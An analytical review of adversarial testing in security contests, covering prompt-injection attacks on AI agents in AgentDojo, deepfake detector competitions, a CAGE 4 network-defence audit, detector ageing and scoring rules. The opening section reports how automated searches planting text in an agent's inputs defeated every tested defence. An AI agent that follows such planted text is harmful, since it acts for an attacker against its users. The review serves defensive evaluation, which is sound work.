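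These rates are hard to compare with those in the original papers because the models, tasks and attackers differ. The researchers' own tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks while reading text that an attacker has planted, give a cleaner comparison. They used 80 scenarios and two kinds of attack: a standard text supplied with the benchmark, and an automated search of up to 800 queries per scenario. The table gives attack success rates for two of the four models they tested, and the share of ordinary tasks that the Gemini agent completed.

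| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: standard text | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | GPT-5 Mini: standard text | GPT-5 Mini: search | Tasks completed by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
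| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

(For Protect AI, the rates leave out tasks that the filter made impossible for the attacker.)

On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed test gave an attack success rate of zero with every defence and with none, so a competition based on it would have declared an eight-way tie. The search succeeded in 47 to 81 per cent of scenarios. It also needed few queries. When it succeeded, the median number of queries to the first success was 13 to 46 for Gemini and 38 to 110 for GPT-5 Mini.

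The defences differed in how well they resisted the search. Nasr and colleagues write that protective instructions left models no more robust than undefended ones, but Spotlighting, which marks the text the agent should trust, cut the search's success on GPT-5 Mini from 75 to 47 per cent. That difference is too large to be sampling error on 80 scenarios, although the researchers say that the search varies a lot from run to run and expect that a bigger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too. PIGuard, a filter, was the most resistant defence on Gemini, but with it the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks.

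The researchers also left out an important type of defence, in which the agent settles its plan before it reads any untrusted text. They reasoned that the attack was bound to fail in most of the selected scenarios, because the planted text can't change the plan. These defences suit only a limited set of tasks, but their omission means the 12 failures are evidence only against defences that try to recognise or resist bad text.

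### Automated search and human attackers

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The participants did not know that the organisers had added defences to some of the agents, but they could watch what an agent did and try again. Participants and the automated search both attacked 29 of the scenarios. At least one participant succeeded in every one of these, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent.

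This compares a crowd with a single run of a program. Three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 per cent, and the search did better than the other two. The contest shows that many attackers together find weaknesses that one automated run misses, but it is not good evidence that a person does better than a program. It also used 2025 models on both sides, so it doesn't show how people compare with current automated attackers.

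The same defences look different when measured by success rate per attempt. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1 per cent of submissions succeeded against the undefended agent and 0.4 per cent against the agent with MELON, so a casual attacker would have found the defended agent much harder to beat. But once somebody finds a text that works, others can copy it, so an organiser who wants to know whether a defence will hold should also report whether anyone broke it. Rates per attempt can also make a defence look worse than it is. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8 per cent of submissions succeeded against an agent with PromptGuard, compared with 9.3 per cent against one without it. The attackers were probably different people, or the same people with more practice, since the filter is unlikely to have helped them.

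### Contests between forgers and detectors

Some deepfake contests include both attackers and defenders. NIST's GenAI evaluation has generators that make synthetic content and discriminators that try to recognise it, and the two DeepFake Game Competitions (DFGC) and the ImageCLEF task are also two-sided. In other contests, teams only attack. *Adversarial Attacks on Deepfake Detectors* (Battiato, Casu and colleagues, 2025) reports on the AADD contest, in which 13 teams altered deepfakes to fool classifiers, only some of which they knew. *2nd Adversarial Attacks on Deepfake Detectors* gives the rules and results of the 2026 edition, run by IPLAB, a laboratory at the University of Catania.

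These contests differ in how much an attacker could learn about the opposing detectors and in who had the last move.

| Contest | What forgers or attackers could learn | Last move |
|---|---|---|
| DFGC 2021 | Scores against the previous phase's detectors, with up to ten entries a day | Detectors |
| DFGC 2022 | Scores after each of three rounds, with two entries a round | Detectors |
| AADD 2026 | Two of the eight classifiers, but no scores before the final entry | Attackers |
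| ImageCLEF 2026 | Nothing about participants' detectors, which came later | Detectors |

DFGC 2021 comes closest to measuring the advantage of moving last. Peng and colleagues scored the final week's fakes against the previous detectors and then again against the final ones. The images were the same, so only the evasion part of the score could change. The median score fell from 2.37 to 2.15. Since the evasion part is twice the difference between 1 and the detectors' average AUC, the AUC rose by about 0.11 for a typical set of fakes. The top score fell from 2.83 to 2.42, so the average AUC must have risen by at least 0.2 against the set that had been leading. Some of this improvement came from tuning to those particular fakes, because the detector teams could submit ten entries a day against them.

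Peng and colleagues also ran the top two models from Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge on the final fakes. The models' AUCs were 0.682 and 0.696, compared with more than 0.9 on Celeb-DF. Celeb-DF also supplied the contest's genuine images, so the fakes caused most of the drop. The fakes combined new generators with adversarial noise, and the result doesn't separate their effects. The forgers were competing against other detectors, so the fakes also transferred to models they weren't made to fool.

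Detectors that did well in the game did not do well on other datasets. The best of them had an AUC of 0.682 on Facebook's test and 0.732 on FaceForensics++. Across all the final detectors, scores in the game barely correlated with scores on either dataset (0.065 and 0.189). The teams evidently learned about their live opponents rather than about deepfakes in general, so a contest with real attackers still needs tests for distribution shift.

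In DFGC 2022, by contrast, Peng and colleagues found adversarial noise in only four of 35 submissions. They thought its effect was minor, perhaps because video compression had weakened it, and the detailed results support them. Each of the four can be paired with a submission from the same team and round that listed the same methods except for the noise. In three of the four pairs, the submission with noise was worse at evading detection. The forgers also had far less feedback than in 2021, so they had less chance to learn what worked. The top three detectors, on average, rated the videos in two final-round entries as more likely genuine than fake, but neither entry used noise.

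In the AADD contests, the attackers moved last. According to IPLAB, teams in 2025 had to fool four classifiers while keeping the images visually similar to the originals. The top three teams scored 2,740, 2,709 and 2,679. In 2026 the organisers supplied 1,600 images and released two classifiers. They then put the altered images through random compression and processing like that on social media, and scored them on six classifiers. The ten ranked teams scored between 1,652 and 5,562. The scores combine visual similarity with success at fooling the classifiers, so the attacks' success rate can't be determined from them. The two years' scores also can't be compared, because the test changed. Each team in 2026 had only one entry and no feedback, so that contest mainly measured how well attacks transferred to hidden models. An attacker who could query those models might do considerably better.

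### Participants' fakes in ImageCLEF 2026

ImageCLEF closed its generation task on 3 April 2026 and opened its detection task four days later. Participants in the generation task could not test their fakes on the detectors entered later, so the fakes were meant to fool detectors but were not adapted to those particular ones.

This helps to explain why participants' fakes were not consistently harder than the organisers' own. One image detector's accuracy did fall from 0.994 to 0.882, but in ImageCLEF's full results only 13 of the 22 image detectors did worse on participants' fakes, and the other nine did better. In the audio task, 13 of 15 detectors did better on participants' fakes.

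That detector correctly classified only 43 and 57 per cent of the images in the two genuine sets, so its 0.994 on the organisers' fakes came partly from calling many images fake. It also stored fingerprints of the team's own 1,002 fakes and automatically marked any match as fake. If ImageCLEF counted those images in the team's score, 0.882 overstates how well the detector did on other teams' fakes.

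The same team's audio detector had the opposite result, catching 97.2 per cent of the organisers' fakes and all of the participants' fakes, though it also flagged 11 per cent of the genuine recordings in a held-out set. Kim, Kim and Woo (2026), in *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection*, argue that defenders can have a structural advantage, because a forger has to evade every model in a detector that combines several.

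The argument is sound for a system that raises the alarm whenever any one of its models does. But Kim and colleagues' detector took a weighted average of four models' probabilities, so three confident mistakes could outweigh one correct answer. Raising the alarm more readily also tends to produce more false alarms. Kim and colleagues compare their detection score of 0.95 with their winning generation score of 0.43, but the two are not on the same scale, because ImageCLEF calculated the generation score by multiplying the share of fakes that evaded detection by a score for audio quality. Their entry scored 0.60 on evasion alone. Most importantly, the detection teams went last in this contest. A forger who could query the combined system would be in a better position, like the attackers who got past language models and their filters together in Nasr and colleagues' tests.

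### A second attacker for CAGE 4

Changing the attacker can shift a defender's score by far more than the gaps that decide a ranking. CAGE Challenge 4 is a benchmark for programs that defend a simulated company network. The defending team loses points when users can't work, when services go down or when the attacker completes a damaging action, so scores are negative and closer to zero is better. The standard attacker follows a script. In their November 2026 audit, *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski tested the benchmark's two reference defenders against that attacker and one they wrote.

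The new attacker has the same actions available as the original, but it takes control of machines faster, returns more often to machines it already controls, and spends more of its time on the two actions that lose the defenders the most points. Against it, the score of one defender, H-MARL Expert, fell from −136 to −843, and the score of the other, KEEP, fell from −187 to −1,116. Both lost about six times as many points as before, but H-MARL Expert still scored higher than KEEP.

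Chance can't explain a change of that size. Rice and colleagues put the standard error of KEEP's average over 100 simulated attacks at about 6 points, which is more than the 4.65 points between first and second place on the challenge's leaderboard but far less than a fall of several hundred. Part of the score has little to do with the attacker. The benchmark deducts a point for every order to restore a machine, even if the simulator discards the order, and these deductions made up 41 per cent of KEEP's loss against the standard attacker.

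Rice and colleagues wrote the second attacker by hand, without searching for weaknesses in either defender, so it was not adaptive. They designed it to do more damage with each machine it controlled. The sixfold loss therefore combines weaker defence with more damage per compromised machine, and running a simple rule-based defender against both attackers would help to separate the two effects. The score of −843 is only an upper bound on H-MARL Expert's worst case, because an attacker who could choose between these two scripts and also search for better ones could push the score lower.

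## What happens to results after a competition ends

After a competition ends, its scores become a worse guide to how well the winning detectors work, because the fakes in circulation keep changing. Some changes come from new generators, which would appear even if nobody read the results. Others can come from adversaries who study the winning systems, the data and the papers, and adjust their fakes to get past the winners.

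If new generators cause most of the decline in detector performance, detectors need frequent retraining and tests need fresh data, and hiding the winning systems would help very little. If adversaries cause most of the decline, publishing a winning system shortens its useful life.

### How to tell the causes apart

A detector's score could fall after a competition because new generators have appeared or because forgers have practised on it. A researcher could separate these causes by comparing a published detector with a similar one whose owner has kept it private. Suppose both had an AUC of 0.90 when the contest ended. Two years later, on fakes from the internet, the published detector scores 0.70 and the private one 0.78. New generators would affect both equally, so they would explain a drop of about 0.12. The published detector's additional drop of 0.08 would suggest that forgers had practised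 on it.

The 0.08 would probably be an underestimate. Fakes designed to evade one detector often evade others, so they could cause some of the private detector's losses. The comparison also works only if both detectors react to new generators in the same way, which is hard to guarantee.

Cropping a fake slightly may help show why a published detector missed it. Cropping can weaken deliberate pixel changes, as it did with the ImageCLEF team's, so if the detector catches the cropped fake, deliberate noise becomes a more plausible explanation than an unfamiliar generator.

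### Old detectors on the fakes of 2024

Most of the evidence on how results age comes from running existing detectors on newer fakes. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a test built from media that people flagged as possible deepfakes during 2024, either on X or through TrueMedia.org, a non-profit that checked suspicious media for journalists and, from September, for the general public. The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages.

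Seven people labelled the items by tracing them to original sources, consulting fact-checkers and looking for signs such as lips out of sync with the sound. They left out any item they could not decide on. Chandra and colleagues then ran three open detectors for each medium on the new material and compared the results with each detector's scores on the benchmarks in its original paper. They also retrained the detectors on 60 per cent of the new material and tested them on the rest. The table gives AUCs.

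| | Open detectors on their original benchmarks | Best open detector on the 2024 material | Best open detector after retraining | Best commercial detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.87 to 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.94 to 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.56 or 0.73 | 0.90 |

(The paper's tables disagree about one of the retrained image detectors.)

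Chandra and colleagues report that the AUC of the open detectors fell by an average of 50 per cent for video, 48 per cent for audio and 45 per cent for images, although the individual scores they give work out to an average fall of about 41 per cent for video. These percentages understate the loss because guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so a detector that drops from 1.0 to 0.5 has fallen by only 50 per cent but can no longer tell fakes from genuine items.

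The commercial detectors did better. Chandra and colleagues tested 22 models from seven companies, using the versions available in December 2024. None reached 90 per cent accuracy. The researchers expect at least that from human analysts, because their own labellers disagreed on fewer than 10 per cent of items. The most accurate commercial models classified 78 per cent of videos, 89 per cent of audio and 86 per cent of images correctly. The audio figure is probably too high, because the detectors' output influenced some of the labels. When the labellers could not trace a clip, they called it fake only if it sounded wrong and at least two commercial detectors had flagged it.

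### How much of the fall is ageing

The 2024 material differs from the older benchmarks in source and difficulty as well as date. Most of the older benchmarks contain fakes that researchers made for them, whereas the 2024 fakes came from the internet. People also tended to send TrueMedia.org items they could not judge, so both the fakes and the genuine items were unusually hard. Detectors can do poorly even on internet video from their own time, as in Facebook's challenge, where the two leading winners had AUCs of only about 0.72 on such video in 2020.

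A breakdown by type of fake gives better evidence of ageing. Two of the open video detectors were on average 21 per cent less accurate on clips that appeared to come from diffusion models, a newer kind of generator that includes OpenAI's Sora. Retraining the detectors on material that included other diffusion clips reduced the difference to 5 per cent. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the detectors had done badly mainly because such clips were unfamiliar. This could happen even if forgers had never studied the detectors.

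The detectors also had weaknesses that did not come from age. They were 17 per cent less accurate on videos in which something other than a face, such as an object or a body, had been altered, and the difference grew to 35 per cent after retraining. Most video detectors check only faces for manipulation, so new training data can't fix the problem unless the design also changes. Even retrained audio detectors were 18 per cent less accurate on clips with background music, which is easy to add and which forgers often add anyway.

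Retraining restored much of the lost performance on video and audio. However, the training and test items came from the same year, so the scores do not show how long a retrained detector would maintain that performance.

### Tests in 2026

In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) tried to measure the benefit of keeping detectors up to date. They work for BitMind, a company whose detectors draw on a permanent online competition. Some participants earn rewards for supplying new fakes and others for submitting detectors that recognise them, and the organisers refresh the test about every four hours. BitMind occasionally builds a fixed version of its own system from the results.

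Miyachi and Uys tested successive versions of the detector on one fixed set of fakes, made by generators that were missing from the training data of an older, static version. The AUC rose from 0.842 to 0.902 on images and from 0.864 to 0.936 on video. The test set stayed the same, so a change in its difficulty can't explain the gain. But the newer versions may be better detectors in general, whether or not their training data is fresher. BitMind could check this by also running all the versions on fakes from older generators. If the newer versions gained just as much there, fresh training data would not be the main reason. The competition also rewards fakes that fool current detectors, so part of the gain may come from exposure to fakes designed to evade detection.

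The April 2026 version had an AUC of 0.915 on the images from Deepfake-Eval-2024 and 0.822 on the videos, slightly above the best commercial results from December 2024. Developers in 2026 have had much more opportunity to study the generators of 2024, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the detector handles fakes made in 2026. Even on the older videos, it caught only 24 per cent of fakes at a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of genuine clips.

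Miyachi and Uys also ran their system on 1.4 million images from a benchmark by Sumsub, an identity verification company. Its AUC fell from 0.936 on the original images to 0.855 after JPEG compression and 0.799 after the images were made smaller. Fewer than half of the open detectors Sumsub tested scored above 0.60 on modern face swaps. Miyachi and Uys cite other work in which detectors trained on data from before 2023 did measurably worse on fakes from 2024 and 2025. They take this as evidence that a fixed detector starts to decay as soon as its training ends. The evidence supports retraining, but they sell a product that depends on that conclusion, and none of these tests distinguishes the effect of new generators from the effect of forgers who have studied the detector.

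### Testing the Facebook winners before release

Facebook expected adversaries to study its challenge. Before the five winning teams published their code, research groups at Oxford, TU Munich and the National University of Singapore tried to trick the models, each with different techniques. According to Meta AI, the groups found ways to make the models miss fakes and flag genuine videos, and learned about how well the models generalised. The groups presented their results at a media forensics workshop in June 2020. Meta AI's summary has no success rates, so it shows that the models had weaknesses but not how much work an attacker would need to exploit them.

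In a separate study, *Adversarial Threats to DeepFake Detection*, Canton Ferrer, Dolhansky and colleagues report that they could easily bypass the winning entries in a practical attack scenario. Some of their attacks used universal perturbations, patterns of small pixel changes that work on many images, so one skilled person can make a pattern and share it with others. All five winners built their detectors on EfficientNet, a family of image-recognition networks, which may also have helped attackers because an attack is more likely to transfer between similar models.

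The stress tests were useful because anyone who downloaded a winning model could learn that it had been fooled, but the tests could not make the models safe to rely on. Finding a weakness takes days or weeks, but repairing it may require a new model, which would then need another round of attacks. These studies also show only what researchers could do, not whether real forgers ever practised on the winners. Comparing published and private detectors could help settle that question.

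### The detection dilemma

Facebook's decision to help the winners publish is an example of the detection dilemma: the more people have access to a detector, the more easily forgers can learn to evade it. *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya, 2021) describes this problem, drawing on workshops with ten people from news organisations, technology companies, machine learning research and human rights work. It proposes grading access to detectors and describes five levels.

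| Level of access | What outsiders get | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Published trained model | The working detector | Any determined forger can hide the traces it looks for |
| Open queries | Almost unlimited answers from the detector | Determined forgers will eventually find a fake that passes |
| Published untrained model | The design, without what the model has learned | A forger needs data, computing power and skill to rebuild it |
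| Controlled service | Limited queries for approved users | Trusted groups can share results at little risk, unless an account leaks |
| Private use | Nothing | Forgers can't practise on it, but it still misses unfamiliar fakes |

To illustrate the danger of open queries, Leibowicz and colleagues calculate that a forger could defeat a detector that is 99.9 per cent accurate by submitting an average of 1,000 variations of the same fake. The calculation assumes that each variation has an independent one in 1,000 chance of passing. Variations of one video are not really independent, and a forger who learns from the detector's answers may need far fewer attempts. Limits on queries still matter, because with the same odds a forger limited to ten variations would have about a 1 per cent chance of success.

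Using a detector also gives forgers information about it. If a platform labels a fake as soon as it appears, the forger learns which version failed. If the platform acts later, or acts against an account without naming the video, the forger learns less. Publishing only the total number of fakes reveals almost nothing. Leibowicz and colleagues therefore suggest using the best detectors sparingly. A small group of trusted organisations would hold them, while journalists and civil society groups would use weaker versions through a service that limits queries. If an item seemed likely to do serious harm, they could pass it to someone with a stronger detector.

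### Open release or restriction

One argument for open release is that it lets more people improve a detector. Meta AI argued that no single organisation could solve the problem alone, and outside researchers who can examine a detector may find a weakness before a forger does. Leibowicz and colleagues worry that if access were restricted, journalists in poorer countries would get little of it, because nobody would fund the organisations that approve users. Open release also lets researchers rerun a winning detector years later, when its developers may have lost their own copy.

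Those who favour restriction point out that nobody can take back a published model. An organiser can close a misused account, but forgers can keep a downloaded detector and train a generator against it indefinitely. Others can then use the improved generator without any expertise. A common reply is that "security through obscurity" fails because capable attackers will work out the design anyway. Leibowicz and colleagues accept that a government intelligence service could steal or rebuild a secret detector. But they argue that restriction would still hinder people who rely on ready-made tools, and that fraud prevention has often depended on keeping methods secret for a time.

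Whether to publish or restrict a detector depends partly on whether it ages more because of new generators or because forgers study it. Restriction works only against forgers who would otherwise study the detector. It doesn't help against new generators, and it may slow the retraining they require by keeping researchers out. So far, there is direct evidence that detectors in circulation perform worse on unfamiliar generators, while the evidence of evasion comes mostly from researchers and contests. This favours publishing research models that few people use in practice. It is a weaker argument for publishing a detector that a platform relies on every day, because forgers have much more reason to study it.

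Access restrictions can also be temporary. Chandra and colleagues give their dataset only to people who can show that they work on deepfake detection or at a research institution, because forgers could use it to develop better fakes. From May 2027 they plan to open it to anyone who accepts the terms, since they expect generators to have advanced far beyond it by then.

### Why scores from different years don't compare

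One response to ageing results is to hold the competition again. Guan, presenting NIST's programme, calls the rapid change in manipulation technology "target drift" and argues that recurring evaluations track progress better than a single one. But Guan warns that NIST's scores from different years are not directly comparable because later datasets were more complex, with more varied media, new kinds of manipulation and more anti-forensic processing, which removes the traces of editing. A score could therefore fall even if detectors had improved.

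The solution is to run old systems on new data and new systems on old data. The following AUCs are invented.

| | 2023 test | 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 winner | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 2026 winner | 0.92 | 0.80 |

The 2026 winner beats the 2023 winner by 0.07 on the old test and by 0.15 on the new one. If the organiser publishes only each year's winning score, the field appears to have got worse, because that score fell from 0.85 to 0.80. The new test is harder for both detectors, lowering the 2026 winner's score by 0.12 and the 2023 winner's by 0.20. The 2023 winner's extra drop of 0.08 is consistent with ageing, because only the older detector had to face fakes made after its training. This is a rough estimate of the effect of ageing, since the newer detector may also cope better with difficult material in general.

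GenConViT, one of the video detectors in Deepfake-Eval-2024, had an AUC of 0.96 on its original benchmarks and 0.63 on the 2024 videos. After retraining, it scored 0.82 on the 2024 videos held back for testing, recovering 0.19 of the 0.33 it had lost. The remaining 0.14 may reflect harder videos or too little training material. The figures don't include the retrained detector's AUC on the old benchmarks, which would show whether it had become worse at recognising older fakes. Forgers can still use old software, so if it had, retraining would have improved the detector less than its new score suggests.

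To prepare for these reruns, organisers need working copies of old entries, which are easier to obtain if teams submit software in containers than if they send only their answers. They also need old test items that nobody has released. When NIST reused its 2019 images, the answers were already public. Organisers can avoid this problem by withholding even a few thousand items from each round.

### Programmes that repeat

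Running contests often is not enough to measure change. In 2024 DARPA's forensics programme funded a series of public challenges, and *AI Forensics Open Research Challenge Evaluations (AI FORCE)* announced new tasks in four-week increments. The first task, from 6 May to 30 June, was to detect AI-generated images, and the second, in June, was to identify which model had made an image. The July task was to tell whether the person shown in a synthetic talking-head video was also controlling it, and the August task was to detect synthetic speech. A schedule like this lets an organiser respond quickly to new technology. But the four tasks were all different, so organisers could not tell from the scores whether detectors were getting better or worse at any of them.

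Britain's deepfake challenge has tested people as well as software. News Media Coalition's *Deepfakes at industrial scale* describes a four-day exercise at Microsoft's London headquarters in February 2026, with more than 350 participants, including INTERPOL and large technology companies. They had to sort large volumes of genuine, fake and partly manipulated media under pressure, in scenarios such as election security and victim identification. The exercise was closer to a real investigation than a leaderboard is, but it is harder to repeat exactly because participants gain experience and different people may attend next time. The government is also developing an evaluation framework to compare detection tools on real threats and identify where they still fall short. If some of the framework's test material stays fixed, it could be used to compare results over time, which is not possible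 with live exercises alone.

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has come closer to repeating a measurement. Its Remote Identity Validation Rally tests products that check a person's identity online, usually from a photograph of an identity document and a selfie. Document checks had proved particularly difficult in an earlier series of tests. According to Biometric Update's *DHS S&T invites applications for ID document authenticity track of RIVR*, the department said the earlier tests gave companies clear targets for improvement, but it did not publish the full document results.

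The 2025 rally had three parts, with very different results. In the first, products had to match a selfie to the photograph on a document. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that 10 of 16 systems met all the minimum thresholds and five met the stricter goals. The second part tested whether products could recognise fraudulent documents. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that, of seven anonymous systems, one met the target for rejecting fraudulent documents and another met the target for accepting genuine ones. Meeting only one target means little, since a system that rejected every document would never accept a fraudulent one. The third part tested whether products could detect an impostor who presents something like a mask or a photograph to the camera.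 Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* places those results between the other two.

In September 2026 the department extended the rally to deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents (Kimery, 2026, *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*). It opened staggered applications for document checks, selfie matching, attack detection and sharing deepfake data, according to a Newsroom America summary of the department's announcement. The following month, Singal (2026) reported on the benchmarks for this second rally in *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing*. The department plans tougher datasets, recurring tests and, by the third rally, results that name the companies.

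Tougher datasets will make the third rally a better test of current threats, but they will make its scores hard to compare with those from 2025. The department could solve this by running each new product on some of the 2025 documents and selfies, and by keeping the 2025 versions of products to run on the new material. Named results would then let a buyer follow one company's product from year to year, which is impossible with anonymous scores like those from the 2025 document test.

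## Scoring rules for rare events, worst cases and gamed metrics

Competitors build for the score, so a scoring rule affects what kind of detector a contest produces as well as who comes first.

A change of scoring rule in speaker recognition, where systems decide whether two recordings contain the same voice, gives some evidence of this. For the core test of its 2010 evaluation, NIST assumed that only one comparison in 1,000 would be a true match. A system's penalty was its miss rate plus 999 times its false alarm rate. A system that always answered "no match" would get a penalty of 1, while one with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent would get at least 9.99. AGNITIO, BUT and CRIM, which entered as one team, tuned their system's scores to the assumed rate of true matches. *Report on performance results in the NIST 2010 speaker recognition evaluation* (Greenberg, Martin and colleagues, 2011)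 describes lower false alarm rates in many systems and suggests that the new rule may have helped. No comparison group of teams worked to the old rule, so other improvements could also explain the drop.

*t-DCF* (2018) offers some counter-evidence. It rescored the ten best entries from each of two ASVspoof contests with a cost-based measure. The 2017 winner stayed first, although some other places changed. In the 2015 contest, the same entry came first whether attacks made up 0.1, 1 or 5 per cent of cases. But the teams had built those entries for the old measure, so rescoring them can't show what the teams would have built for the new one.

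### When fakes are rare

The winning detector in the SAFE video contest caught 84 per cent of fakes and flagged 12 per cent of genuine videos. On a test with equal numbers of fake and genuine videos, 84 of every 96 alarms would be correct. But if one in 10,000 uploads to a platform were fake, every 10,000 uploads would produce an average of 0.84 correct alarms and about 1,200 false ones, so about one alarm in 1,430 would be correct.

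Dolhansky and colleagues proposed weighted precision to make this visible in a contest's results:

wP = TP / (TP + αFP)

Here TP is the number of fakes the detector flags and FP is the number of genuine items it flags. If the uploads contain x genuine items per fake and the test contains y, then α = x/y. In the example, x is 9,999 and y is 1, so wP = 84 / (84 + 9,999 × 12) = 0.0007, which is again one in 1,430.

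With α = 100, the weighted precision of Selim Seferbekov's model on the organic clips in Facebook's challenge falls from 98 per cent to about 33 per cent at the strict threshold, and from 54 per cent to about 1 per cent at the looser threshold that caught nine tenths of the fakes. Even α = 100 may be too low, since Dolhansky and colleagues think that fewer than one video in a million may be a deepfake.

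The organisers still ranked the entries by log loss, because weighted precision can be extremely small and somewhat noisy. If half the organic clips were fake, the strict threshold flagged about 250 fakes and five genuine clips. Flagging one more genuine clip would have lowered weighted precision from 33 to 29 per cent, and flagging one fewer would have raised it to 38 per cent.

Fakes are common in the videos some users check. If a newsroom checked only suspicious videos and a quarter of them were fake, 70 per cent of the SAFE winner's alarms would be right. An organiser therefore has to say what the detector is for before choosing a scoring rule.

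The SAFE results are discouraging for large platforms. Trapeznikov and colleagues report that none of the detectors could work at false alarm rates below 0.01. If one upload in 10,000 were fake, a detector with that false alarm rate would be right in only one alarm in 101, even if it caught every fake. For half of its alarms to be right, the winner would have to flag only one genuine video in about 12,000 while catching the same share of fakes as it did in the contest.

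### How many genuine items a test needs

SAFE video had 1,064 genuine clips, too few to show that a detector had reached such a low rate. If a detector's true false alarm rate is p, the chance that it gets through n independent genuine items without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 0.05 gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

By the rule of three, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for an event's probability is 3/n when no events occur in n cases and n is above 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who report that no patient has died or suffered a particular complication.

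An organiser needs about 3,000 genuine items, and a detector that flags none of them, to certify a false alarm rate below 0.001 with 95 per cent confidence. A perfect result on SAFE video's 1,064 clips would only have shown that the rate was below about 0.003. Certifying the rate of one in 12,000 would take about 36,000 items.

Good detectors can easily fail such a test. A detector with a true error rate of 0.0005, half the limit, has only a 22 per cent chance of classifying 3,000 items without an error. The organiser can allow one error, but then needs about 4,700 items for the same guarantee.

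Wang and colleagues' main detection test in ASVspoof 5 had 138,688 genuine recordings, enough that a detector with a false alarm rate of 0.001 would raise about 139 false alarms. But the recordings came from 737 speakers in one collection of audiobooks. The rule of three assumes independent items drawn at random from the material the user will encounter, so it can't be used to certify how the detector will treat phone calls. It also doesn't limit an attacker's success rate, because attackers don't choose items at random.

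### Who sets the threshold

Even a large test can give a misleading result if the organiser picks each detector's threshold after seeing the answers. ASVspoof 5 measured cost both ways. Wang and colleagues assumed that one recording in 20 was fake and that missing a fake cost ten times as much as flagging a genuine recording. This gives

cost = 1.9 × (share of genuine recordings flagged) + (share of fakes missed)

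The minimum cost uses the best threshold for each detector, which the organisers can find only with the correct labels. The actual cost uses a threshold calculated from the assumed costs and the assumed share of fakes. The actual cost is meaningful only if the detector's scores are calibrated log-likelihood ratios, which measure how much better a recording fits one explanation (genuine or fake) than the other. *Tandem Assessment of Spoofing Countermeasures and Automatic Speaker Verification* (2020) calls the loss at the best threshold "discrimination loss" and the extra loss from a badly placed threshold "calibration loss".

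Calibration loss can be large. *WeDefense* (2026) reports that calibrating one detector on the development data cut its actual cost on the ASVspoof 5 test from 0.417 to 0.224, without changing how it ranked the recordings. The calibrated detector's cost on the development data was only 0.047, and *WeDefense* warns that a mismatch between training and test data often ruins calibration.

Wang and colleagues ranked entries by minimum cost and encouraged teams to calibrate their scores but didn't require it. Calibrating didn't improve a team's rank, because calibration that preserves the order of the scores doesn't change the minimum cost. *Unmasking Deepfakes* (2025) found that the model with the lowest minimum cost, 0.117, fell outside its top ten by equal error rate. The model must have ordered the recordings in a way that suited the assumed costs. The paper attributes the difference partly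 to better calibration, but that wouldn't have lowered the minimum cost. The model's advantage was tiny, since one with a much better equal error rate had a minimum cost of 0.119.

In SAFE video, competitors had to label each clip real or generated, so they set their own thresholds without seeing the test. On processed video, the Naples team's detector caught 66 per cent of fakes, down from 84 per cent on unprocessed video, and flagged 18 per cent of genuine videos, up from 12 per cent. The Milan team's detector still caught 82 per cent of fakes, but it flagged 41 per cent of genuine videos, up from 16 per cent. Requiring labels is useful because the results show that one detector mostly missed more fakes and the other mostly raised more false alarms, which the AUCs of 0.82 and 0.77 don't show.

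A fixed threshold can make a good detector lose a contest over a setting that a buyer with labelled examples could easily change. But a platform facing a new generator usually doesn't have such examples. If the organiser publishes both scores, buyers can see how much they would gain by adjusting the threshold.

### The average and the worst group

An average score can hide a group on which a detector is useless, as it did with the Arabic recordings in SAFE audio. The table gives AUCs for the top five SAFE video teams, along with each team's lowest score on any one source of genuine video and on any one generator.

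| Team | Overall | Worst genuine source | Worst generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naples | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Milan | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| DASH | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| LEmma1727 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Truebees | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

Naples leads in every column, but Milan falls from second to last if the organisers rank the five teams by their worst genuine source. Which column matters depends on the user. A forger who knows the detector can choose the generator it handles worst, so the last column is closer to what a platform would face from such an attacker. Drivers who post dashcam footage aren't choosing it to defeat a detector, but they would suffer most of the false alarms.

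The groups can also be demographic. Hazirbas, Bitton and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI*, matched 4,945 videos from Facebook's private test with the age, gender and apparent skin type of the people in them. Seferbekov's first-placed model had a log loss of 0.265 on people with the darkest of six skin types, compared with 0.202 to 0.219 for the other four winning models. Nearly half of the genuine videos that Seferbekov's model wrongly flagged showed people with the two darkest skin types, who made up about a third of those in the wider collection.

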